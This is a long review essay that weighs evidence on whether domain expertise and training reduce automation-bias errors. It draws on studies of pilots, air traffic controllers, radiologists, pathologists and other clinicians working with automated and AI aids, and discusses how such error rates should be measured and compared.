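# Whether Expertise and Training Reduce Automation-Bias Errors

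## The errors, and what counts as experience or training

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other available information. The aid can be a cockpit warning system, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or a chatbot that drafts an answer. Such aids are mostly right, and people who use them often do better overall than people who don't. But someone who has stopped checking will repeat the aid's mistakes, including ones they would have caught working alone.

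Research on automation-bias errors began in aviation in the 1990s, where psychologists sorted them into two kinds. Skitka describes both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person accepts or acts on wrong advice from the aid, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

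A driver who uses a navigation app can make both commission and omission errors. She makes a commission error if the app directs her into a street that has become one-way and she turns past the no-entry sign. She makes an omission error if she is driving a tall van, the app doesn't warn her of a low bridge, and she misses the road sign because she relies on the app for such warnings. A radiologist who reads mammograms with marking software can make the same errors. He may miss a tumour in an area the software left unmarked (omission), or call a healthy woman back for tests because the software marked a harmless spot (commission). The safeguard against both errors is verification, which means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting. The driver can check the app against road signs, and the radiologist can check the software against his own reading of the image.

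The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as a problem that persists with new AI tools. The classic findings came from aviation and monitoring systems that contained no AI, but the report cites evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They left more wrong suggestions uncorrected when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. According to the report, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. Researchers have long disagreed about how far it also varies with experience and training, partly because they use those two words for several things.

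### Four meanings of experience and training

Domain expertise is skill in the task itself, such as flying an aircraft or reading mammograms. A radiologist with twenty years of experience has it even when she is using a new program for the first time. It should help, because an expert is more likely to notice a wrong suggestion and more willing to overrule it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Those with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI's figures.

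Computer prompts can also make the most skilled readers less accurate, even when they help the least skilled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of readers who used computer prompts to look for cancers. The prompts raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 0.145 among the six most discriminating. An average across all readers would have hidden this harm to the best ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that prompts help weak readers find cancers they would have overlooked, whereas strong readers would have found most of those cancers anyway and are affected mainly when prompts are missing or misplaced.

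System experience is time spent working with a particular aid, whether or not it has failed. It can offset the effect of domain expertise. When an aid has been right for months, its user has steady evidence that checking wastes time. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of decision support for prescribers, argues that a more accurate aid may reduce total errors, but it increases automation bias and leaves the clinician less able to catch the failures that remain. A trade article, PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, summarises a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt as finding that experience and confidence in one's own decisions lower reliance, while familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept wrong information.

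A user who has watched the aid fail has learnt that it does fail, and perhaps on which cases. Senior pilots and doctors often have a great deal of both domain expertise and experience with the system. A study that sorts people by years in the job may therefore combine two opposing effects.

Instruction means telling people that the aid can fail, or that automation bias exists, without letting them experience a failure. In Skitka's second experiment, for example, 144 students did a simulated flying task. The experimenters told all of them that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that their gauges and map were always accurate. They told one group that they could check the aid's directives against those instruments, and another that they must. They told a further group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

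Instruction changes what people know, but ignorance may not be the main problem. In Skitka's first experiment, the students already underestimated their aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 false directives.

Failure-exposure training is practice in which the trainer makes the aid fail so that trainees experience its errors first-hand. A flight instructor might set off a false engine-fire warning in a simulator and watch whether the crew check the engine instruments before shutting anything down. The exercise gives people a reason to check the aid and some practice at doing so. It could also make them distrust good advice, an error researchers call algorithm aversion.

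A fall in automation bias is, by itself, little evidence of a change in algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on a task in which people first identified something alone and then received advice. The cadets were less likely to switch to wrong advice, but their reluctance to follow correct advice was not similarly lower. A trial of training that scored only the wrong-advice cases would miss this reluctance, and a trainee who had learnt to ignore the aid would get a perfect score.

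### Which occasions to count

Safety analysts express the chance that a person fails at a defined task as a human error probability. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give its most useful form as a fraction: how often people made a particular error, divided by how often they could have made it. An operator who misreads a dial 3 times in 1,000 readings has a human error probability of 0.003 for that task. (The handbook's vocabulary differs from the psychologists'. There an omission error is any failure to perform a task or step, and a commission error is any task or step that a person performs incorrectly, with or without an automated aid.)

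For automation bias, an opportunity exists only when the aid is wrong or silent about a real problem. Nobody can be misled by correct advice. The useful measure is therefore the wrong-aid error rate, the share of those occasions on which people err. It is linked to the overall toll by a multiplication:

share of all cases with a wrong aid and a human error = share of cases on which the aid is wrong × wrong-aid error rate

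Suppose an aid is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and its user makes an error in 4 of those 5. The user's errors occur in 4 percent of all cases, but the wrong-aid error rate is 80 percent. If the manufacturer improves the aid until it is wrong in only 1 of 100 cases, the user's errors drop to 0.8 percent of all cases, even though the user is no more careful. Experience and training act on the user, so only the wrong-aid error rate can show their effect.

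A published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Their 28 experts each judged 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI. The rate refers to cases in which wrong advice overturned an expert's initially correct estimate. If the 7 percent is a share of all aided judgments, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the same errors would make up 28 percent of the wrong-advice cases. If it is already a share of the wrong-advice cases, it needs no such correction. Raw counts are even harder to interpret. *What is Human in Judgment?* lists 143 instances of automation bias in one of its samples and 20 in the other, but these counts can't be meaningfully compared without dividing each by the number of times that sample received wrong advice.

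Even with the right denominator, an error rate includes ordinary errors as well as those caused by automation bias, because some cases are hard enough that people would get them wrong without an aid. To find out how many, researchers need an unaided baseline, which is the error rate of comparable people on the same cases without the aid.

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these 6, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. (Skitka's discussion puts accuracy with the aid at 65 percent on these events, but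 the average number of misses implies 59 percent.) The events were easy to spot, so almost all of the aided group's misses were due to the aid's presence. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others.

Commission errors on that task had no baseline, because a person without an aid has no directive to follow. In diagnosis, however, a doctor can reach the same wrong conclusion alone, so a study without an unaided condition will attribute some of her ordinary mistakes to the software. Rosbach and colleagues addressed this case by case, counting only judgments that had initially been right. Their method can still count a few errors the aid didn't cause, since people sometimes change a correct answer on a second look for unrelated reasons.

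### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

There are several ways to compare the error rates, and the choice matters. In an invented study, 100 novices and 100 experts each judge one case with an aid that gives wrong advice, and 80 novices and 60 experts go wrong. Comparable groups judge the same case without the aid, and 30 novices and 10 experts go wrong.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the aid | 30% | 10% |
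| Errors when the aid is wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 50 | 50 |
| Ratio of aided to unaided error rate | 2.7 | 6.0 |

The results for these 200 people can be accurately reported in several ways. With the wrong aid, 60 percent of experts err, compared with 80 percent of novices, a difference of 20 percentage points. The experts' error rate is 0.75 of the novices' rate, which a summary could report as "a quarter fewer errors". The odds of error are errors divided by correct answers, which gives 80/20, or 4, for novices and 60/40, or 1.5, for experts, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. A careless reader will take this to mean that novices err 2.7 times as often, when they err 1.33 times as often. A summary could also report that experts answer correctly twice as often as novices, 40 percent of the time compared with 20.

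When errors are rare, the measures behave differently. If novices err 2 percent of the time and experts 1.5 percent, the novices' rate is again 1.33 times the experts' and the odds ratio is close to that, at 1.34, but the difference has shrunk to half a percentage point. A hospital that wants to know how many patients its experts would spare from errors needs the difference. An analyst who adjusts a basic error probability with multipliers for conditions such as inexperience needs a ratio, but a ratio from a task that most people fail may not hold for one that hardly anyone fails.

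In the table, the wrong aid raises the error rate by 50 percentage points over baseline in both groups, so by that measure expertise gives no protection against automation bias. Experts make fewer errors than novices with the wrong aid only because their baseline error rate is lower. By the ratio of aided to unaided errors, they look worse off than the novices, since their error rate rises sixfold. Depending on the measure, the same four error rates could be used to argue that experts are safer, equally vulnerable or more vulnerable.

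*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on middle-ear infections with medical students and primary-care physicians, reports automation bias as a ratio. Values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people towards the wrong diagnosis. The ratio was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for physicians with eleven or more years of experience. That is a clear gradient, but a clinic cannot tell from it how much the two groups differ in wrong diagnoses per hundred.

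### The two main views

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is the best-known statement of the view that experience protects people only a little. It concludes that automation bias occurs in both naive and expert participants and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

The other view is that experience protects substantially. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Very experienced readers still rated 45.5 percent of the wrong-advice cases correctly, against 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also lends this view some support, since evidence of automation bias was weak or absent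 in the studies it covers where domain experts did tasks from their own work. However, many of the studies that did find the bias had recruited online crowd workers with no stake in the answer, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

Neither side claims that experts are immune, since even the very experienced radiologists erred on more than half of the cases with bad advice. The two sides disagree about how much less often experts err than novices, and whether the difference is large enough to rely on.

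## Evidence that experience protects only a little

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects naive and expert participants alike. The review also covers complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who trusts it. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and it leads to omission errors because the person doesn't notice when the automation fails. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to complacency too, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

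Examples of experts who erred are not enough to show that experience protects only a little. If experts erred on 30 percent of occasions and novices on 60 percent, both groups would show automation bias, yet expertise would have halved the error rate. Very high error rates among experts would be better evidence, because they leave little room for protection however often novices err. So would a small gap between experts and novices on the same task, or a group of experts whose most experienced members do no better than the rest.

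### Pilots who followed a wrong aid

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared paper checklists with two kinds of electronic checklist in a simulated flight that involved an engine shutdown. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), when an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75 percent followed the advice, even though cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots who used a paper checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine.

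The paper checklist provides a baseline without automation, so the comparison shows how automation affected people who already had the skill. It raised their error rate from 25 to 75 percent. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of crews, and simulator studies with professional pilots tend to be small. With four crews in each condition, those rates would mean one error against three, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. With twenty crews in each, chance would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time.

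Six years later, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with electronic instrument displays ("glass cockpits") in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. The pilots made omission errors in 55 percent of the cases where one was possible. When the warning system falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67 percent of them recalled other signs of fire that had not been there.

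The small sample matters less for the fire warning because the result was so lopsided. If 20 pilots meet a false warning and all 20 obey it, the true rate among such pilots is very probably above 80 percent. A more serious problem is that the warning was a single, unusual event. A pilot can usually land on one engine but may lose the aircraft by ignoring a real fire, so some pilots may have seen that the remaining indicators looked normal and still shut the engine down as a precaution.

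The false memories count against that explanation. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recounts that pilots justified the shutdown by citing confirming indicators they believed they had seen. Someone who had knowingly acted without confirmation would have had little reason to remember any. Still, a few pilots may have acted out of caution and filled in the missing signs later, since people often reconstruct their reasons after a decision.

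In the 1998 experiment, the more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. A strong protective effect would have produced the opposite result, but the comparison is weak. All the participants were already glass-cockpit pilots, so even the less experienced ones were not novices like those in student experiments. Senior pilots also tend to have more experience with the system, which could offset the benefit of their flying skill. The finding therefore doesn't show that skill causes omissions, but it does suggest that an airline can't count on seniority to prevent them, because seniority brings habit as well as skill.

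The most and least experienced pilots responded to the false fire warning in the same way. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. She and her colleagues found this link after the fact, so careful pilots may simply describe themselves as accountable. Still, it suggests that pilots differ in their checking habits and that years in the job do not guarantee good ones.

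### Why skill may go unused

Experience could fail to protect pilots because it teaches them to judge by recognition, which works better for physical cues outside the cockpit than for electronic displays. In Mosier's example, a novice uses calculations and landmarks to work out when to begin a descent, while an experienced pilot looks out of the window and recognises the right moment. Recognition is fast and usually accurate when the cues are physical. Electronic displays have to be read more slowly, because the pilot must compare each reading with the others and with the system's current mode to check that they are all consistent.

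The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg shows that a quick look can miss an error. Investigators believed that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and it flew into mountains several miles short of the airport. The two settings look much alike on the panel. The crew had misread the automation's mode rather than followed wrong advice, but the same check, comparing the setting with the mode and the rate of descent, would have exposed the mistake.

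Mosier argues that experience can even work against pilots, because it gives them strong expectations about what the displays should show. A pilot who knows that engine fires come with certain other indications may "see" them once the warning appears, while a beginner who doesn't know the pattern couldn't fill it in from memory. This is a plausible explanation of the experts' false memories, but nobody has shown that novices have fewer of them.

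In the 1992 checklist study, Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who performed the procedure from memory with crews who worked through the checklist. They concluded that both working from memory and relying on a checklist's indication of the system's state discourage crews from gathering information. Practice lets crews perform a procedure from memory, so as they become more fluent they may look at fewer instruments.

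Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, which helps predict when skill will matter. In the weak form, people follow an aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they follow the aid although they are aware of such evidence. Domain expertise should protect least against the weak form, because a pilot's skill at reading engine gauges is useless if he doesn't look at them. It should help more when he has seen the gauges and must decide whether to believe them or the automated warning.

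A later experiment gives some support to this prediction. As Mosier describes it, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more indicators and double-checked more of them. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed less accurately. Experts evidently do verify information when they notice a conflict and have time to resolve it. A wrong aid is most dangerous to them when it keeps them from noticing the conflict or when they have to act at once.

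### Pilots and students on different tasks

The effect of expertise may not be reliably measured by comparing these pilots with the students in Skitka's first experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published as a journal article in 1999. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, and before the test they received instructions and flew two five-minute practice trials of the full task.

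| | Professional pilots (1998) | Students (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission errors when the aid failed | 55% | 41% |
| Misses without an aid | no such group | 3% |
| Commission errors | 100%, on a false fire warning | 65%, over six false directives |

Dividing 55 by 41 gives 1.34, as if professional pilots missed a third more than students. The figure is meaningless as a measure of expertise, because the tasks differed as well as the people:

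observed ratio = effect of expertise × effect of the task

The effect of the task is the error rate the same people would have on the pilots' flights divided by their error rate on the students' flights. Nobody has measured this ratio. If it were 2, students would have missed 82 percent of the events in the pilots' simulator, and expertise would have cut errors by a third. If it were 1, pilots really would be worse than students. The two studies give only the combined effect of task and expertise, so they can't show how much is due to each.

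The tasks differed in ways that could easily change the rates. Skitka's students had events that were hard to miss, as the 3 percent baseline shows, and the experimenters assured them that their gauges were always accurate. A working pilot has to consider that a gauge, too, may be faulty. The stakes also differed, because ignoring a fire warning in a real aircraft would endanger everyone on board, while the students risked a lower score if they ignored a directive.

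Scoring rules also affect measured error rates. Skitka counted a miss only when a student made no response at all, so pressing the wrong button was not an omission error. Under this rule, students without the aid avoided a miss on the six critical events 97 percent of the time. On the 88 events for which the aid gave correct directions, only correct responses counted, and these students averaged 71.85, or 82 percent. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring rule, even though the same students did both parts on the same screen. Comparisons between laboratories that use different rules are even less reliable.

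Some of the students were much readier than others to follow false directives, although none had any real training. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23 percent made all six. If every student had had a 65 percent chance of following each false directive, only about 8 percent would have followed all six. Giving each pilot one false fire warning could not reveal such differences, because a pilot who always obeys and one who obeys half the time can look the same on a single trial.

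Even without figures for students, the pilots' error rates limit how much expertise could have helped. If professional pilots missed 55 percent of the events in a simulator, expertise can't have reduced the error rate by more than 45 percent, because novices could have missed at most 100 percent of the same events. By the same reasoning, the 75 percent error rate with the automated checklist allows a reduction of at most 25 percent, and the 100 percent error rate with the false fire warning allows none.

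This is the best argument for weak protection that the pilot studies can provide, since it doesn't depend on a matched group of novices. The limits are approximate, because each error rate is estimated from a sample. They also apply only to the events tested. Experimenters choose events that they expect to mislead people, and expertise may help more with ordinary ones. On a task where experts err 10 percent of the time, the same calculation would allow a reduction of up to 90 percent, so it couldn't show that protection is weak.

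### Pilots and non-pilots on the same task

Singh and colleagues (1998) compared pilots with non-pilots on the same simulated flight tasks. The pilots caught more of the automation's failures but still showed the complacency effect, so their skill did not stop automation from harming their monitoring.

The pilots caught more failures than the non-pilots, so a hospital or airline that wants fewer missed failures would be right to prefer experts. But the pilots' advantage may come entirely from their skill at monitoring instruments, which they do for a living and should do better than non-pilots with or without automation. Because the pilots still showed automation bias, expertise did not protect them completely, though it may have protected them partially.

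Laboratory flight tasks may also understate how much expertise helps pilots. Keeping a symbol on a moving target and watching a few gauges takes only a small part of the skill that airline flying requires. A pilot in a real cockpit knows how a failing engine sounds and feels, which readings should move together and what the weather is likely to do. Each of these could alert her to a failure that the automation had missed, and none is available in a simplified simulation. The comparison between the two groups is fair, but the experts' advantage is probably smaller in these tasks than at work.

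Two further studies tested only experts, with and without automation. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) studied general aviation pilots, who fly private and other non-airline aircraft. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engines than when they monitored the engines themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid missed a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they looked for the same conflict without the aid.

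The controllers' eye movements suggest why. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than they did when working without the aid. They knew how to recognise two aircraft on conflicting courses, and many would presumably have noticed these if they had been looking. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the weak form of automation bias, and it is the form that skill should do least to prevent.

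Neither study included novices, so neither can show how much expertise reduces the error rate. But both are evidence against a common objection to the student experiments, that undergraduates have no stake in a computer game and relax as soon as a machine can do the work. Controllers and pilots have spent their careers learning to stay alert, and the automation still made them worse at finding the problems it missed. However, the controllers' result rests on a single failure of the aid, and people may be least watchful when they have just seen an aid work well. The result may therefore apply more to a first failure than to later ones.

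### Clinicians

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had experienced mammogram readers examine films with marking software and comparable readers examine them without it. Some films showed cancers that the software had not marked. Readers with the software recognised 21 percent of these cancers, compared with 46 percent for readers without it.

The readers missed 54 percent of the cancers when working alone and 79 percent when the software did not flag them. The films were evidently hard, since trained readers working alone missed more than half of the cancers, but the software's failure to flag them still added 25 percentage points. The 79 percent error rate also leaves little room for expertise to have helped, because novices who missed every cancer would have done only 21 points worse. Alberdi and colleagues did not test novices, but the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared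 readers at different levels of experience and found a considerable difference between them.

Readers of electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity, show a similar pattern. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues cite a cardiology study by Bond and colleagues in which both experts and non-experts became less accurate when a system recommended an incorrect diagnosis. They also cite it as evidence that experts are less susceptible than non-experts. Both descriptions can be true of the same data, so the study may appear to support either side, depending on which description a reviewer quotes.

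Kücking and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest evidence among these studies that skill does matter. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 210 nurses and physicians in Germany examined photographs of chronic wounds and judged whether the skin at the edge was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. They judged six images alone and then six with an AI system's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers told participants about the recommendations but not that they could be wrong.

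Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46 percent for those without it. That is a difference of 17 percentage points, or about a third fewer errors. The difference shrank to 12.5 points after the researchers adjusted for profession, age, gender, performance on the first six images and how useful people found the system. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.5 to 19.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

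This certificate is a qualification in treating wounds, not a course on the failings of AI, so it counts here as domain expertise. The result therefore counts against the view that expertise protects only a little. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the training. People who seek out a certificate may already be more careful, and would check recommendations even without the training.

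Some of the difference may also reflect skill at the task rather than protection against automation bias, since trained participants would make fewer ordinary errors even with no AI present. The question had two possible answers, so someone guessing blindly would agree with half of the wrong recommendations without being influenced by them. The untrained participants agreed with 46 percent, which is close to half, and some of that agreement must have been ordinary error. Adjusting for performance on the first six images only partly corrects for this, because six images give a rough measure of skill.

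That rough measure still predicted how often participants agreed with wrong recommendations. In the researchers' model, someone who had judged five of the first six images correctly would agree with them about 8 percentage points less often than an otherwise similar person who had judged three correctly. Age had no effect. Participants aged 40 or over agreed with 40 percent of the wrong recommendations and younger ones with 38 percent. If age is a fair stand-in for years in the job, these clinicians were protected by demonstrated skill and specific training but not by more years of work.

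The comparison between professions is less clear. Physicians agreed with 37.5 percent of the wrong recommendations and nurses with 39.4 percent. After adjustment, the gap grew from 2 points to 9 in the physicians' favour. That could happen if a larger share of the nurses held the wound-care certificate, which would have offset any advantage the physicians had. Expertise would seem to make a large difference if defined by the certificate, but almost none in the raw figures if defined by a medical degree.

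The 2026 pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues found that experience reduced reliance on AI but can't show how much it reduced errors. Of the 28 participants, 15 had more than 15 years of experience and only two had less than five, so the estimate for the least experienced is based on very little data. The experiment included nobody from outside the field.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a tumour-cell estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of 560 aided judgments, a participant moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 errors and created 38. The reported automation bias rate of 7 percent is those 38 errors as a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right. The error rate when the AI was wrong must be higher, so the 7 percent is not proof that pathologists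 are much harder to mislead than pilots.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, when a person ignores the AI's figure, to 1, when she adopts it completely. The average was 0.51, so participants moved about halfway towards the AI's figure. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. The total drop of 0.18 is substantial compared with the average. But the measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. A senior pathologist who relies less on the AI will adopt fewer of its errors but also fewer of its corrections, so the net effect on her accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

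Time pressure could cancel part of this advantage. When participants had only ten seconds for each image, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one step of experience had lowered it. The AI spoiled 19 judgments both with and without the countdown, but the spoiled estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. A hurried pathologist with 12 years of experience may therefore rely on the AI about as much as an unhurried one with 7 years.

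## Evidence that experts err much less often

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

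| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Wrong-aid error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

When the aid's suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists erred 26 percentage points less often than the inexperienced ones, or about a third fewer errors. When the suggestions were correct, all three groups scored about 80 percent. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would therefore see almost no difference between them and would not learn how they perform when the aid is wrong.

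Most of the benefit appeared among the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. Moderately experienced readers erred only 5 percentage points less often than inexperienced ones. The very experienced group had only five members, but chance is unlikely to explain their lead. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 38 percentage points for the gap between the very experienced and inexperienced groups. That interval accounts for the choice of readers but not the choice of mammograms, and a different set of 12 might have produced a different gap.

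The higher figures measure the radiologists' accuracy when they had a correct suggestion, not their normal accuracy. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes the experienced readers' accuracy as falling from 82 to 45.5 percent, but the two scores come from different mammograms. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the 26-point gap could reflect ordinary skill at reading mammograms as well as resistance to bad advice.

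Both sides of the debate can therefore cite this experiment, one for the gap and the other for the very experienced readers' error rate of 54.5 percent. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also swayed the highly experienced ones, though to a lesser extent.

The groups differed more when the suggested category was too high, making a finding look more suspicious than it was. Errors in this direction lead to needless tests rather than missed cancers. For these suggestions, Dratsch and colleagues measured an average "degree of bias" of 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced readers and 1.2 among very experienced readers.

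The groups probably differed in more than experience. The very experienced radiologists were presumably older, and colleagues who read mammograms poorly may have moved to other work, which would leave a better-than-average group. The setting was also artificial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, because they cannot establish how large the effect is in a clinic.

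### Clinicians tested with and without the aid

Three studies did measure how clinicians performed alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is the most favourable to experts. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

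Without the software, the residents and the neuroradiologists each, as a group, rated the harmless spots "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings. When the software had marked the same spots, the residents' count fell to 7, the middle group's fell from 18 to 14, and the neuroradiologists' stayed at 19. Since the residents and neuroradiologists had the same count without the software, better unaided reading of these spots can't explain why only the residents' count fell between those two groups.

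The residents also acted on their doubts, which matters because a reader who only moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" has not made an error. They recommended follow-up examinations for 10 of the 30 harmless findings when working alone and for 22 with the software. The neuroradiologists recommended them for 11 without the software and 9 with it. At the rates with the software, for every 100 false marks the residents would send about 43 more patients for a needless examination than the neuroradiologists would.

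The residents had good reason to defer to the software, because it raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 percent. The neuroradiologists had less to gain, since they found nearly all of the aneurysms with or without it.

Each group had only three people, so one very suggestible resident could account for much of the shift. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant change only among the residents, which doesn't show that residents and neuroradiologists differed significantly from each other. The groups also differed in age and sex, since the residents were all women aged 26 to 30 and the neuroradiologists were all men aged 36 to 50.

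The result applies to commission errors. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch every aneurysm, and they worried little about ones it might miss. The neuroradiologists also read scans about a quarter faster with the software. If they saved that time by searching unmarked areas less thoroughly, they could resist false marks and still overlook an unmarked aneurysm.

A much larger experiment gives experts less credit. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 259 Swedish medical students and primary-care physicians diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid. They then saw the same photographs again with diagnoses from an invented AI, which was wrong about 3 of them. The study's automation-bias ratio concerns people who had first diagnosed one of those 3 images correctly:

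automation-bias ratio = number who switched to a wrong diagnosis ÷ number who kept the right one

Across all participants, 174 correct diagnoses became wrong and 148 stayed correct, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for students was 1.4, which means they abandoned about 58 percent of their correct diagnoses (1.4 divided by 2.4). It was 1.2 (55 percent) for physicians with up to 5 years of experience, 1.1 (52 percent) for those with 6 to 10 years, and 0.9 (47 percent) for those with 11 or more years.

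A ratio below 1 therefore means that slightly fewer than half of the experienced physicians' correct diagnoses became wrong, so the AI still did harm, although the researchers describe these physicians as not misled. They were 11 percentage points less likely than students to abandon a correct diagnosis, a reduction of about a fifth.

The most experienced physicians nevertheless lost slightly more accuracy than the students did. On the 3 images with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 56 to 36 percent, while the students' fell from 35 to 17 percent. The physicians had more correct answers to lose. Out of 100 judgments, they would get 56 right alone and the AI would spoil about 27 of those. The students would get 35 right, of which it would spoil about 20. (Each group also corrected a few initial mistakes on the second viewing.)

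The researchers recruited physicians at their regular educational meetings and students through online invitations, so the students may have been unusually interested volunteers. They sorted the physicians by years of clinical work, which is only a rough guide to how many ears each had examined. The 3 images were also hard, since participants diagnosed them correctly only 41 percent of the time without the AI. Experience might protect people better on cases they find easy.

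Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant received 3 of 21 examinations at random and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis and confidence. When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points, from 59.0 to 49.4 percent, and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3 points, from 68.6 to 64.3 percent.

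The three studies can be compared by their error rates on the cases where the AI was wrong:

| Study and error | Least experienced, alone | Least experienced, with wrong aid | Most experienced, alone | Most experienced, with wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: needless follow-up | 33% | 73% | 37% | 30% |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media*: wrong diagnosis | 65% | 83% | 44% | 64% |
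| Rainey and colleagues: wrong diagnosis | 41% | 51% | 31% | 36% |

In all three studies, the more experienced group made fewer errors when the aid was wrong: 59 percent fewer in the aneurysm study, 23 percent fewer in the eardrum study and 29 percent fewer in the radiography study. Patients benefit from that difference whatever its cause. But the aneurysm study is the only one in which the whole gap appeared after the aid's mistakes. In the eardrum study, the whole gap existed beforehand. In the radiography study, the gap was 15 points when the AI was wrong, and about 10 of those points existed before the participants saw any feedback.

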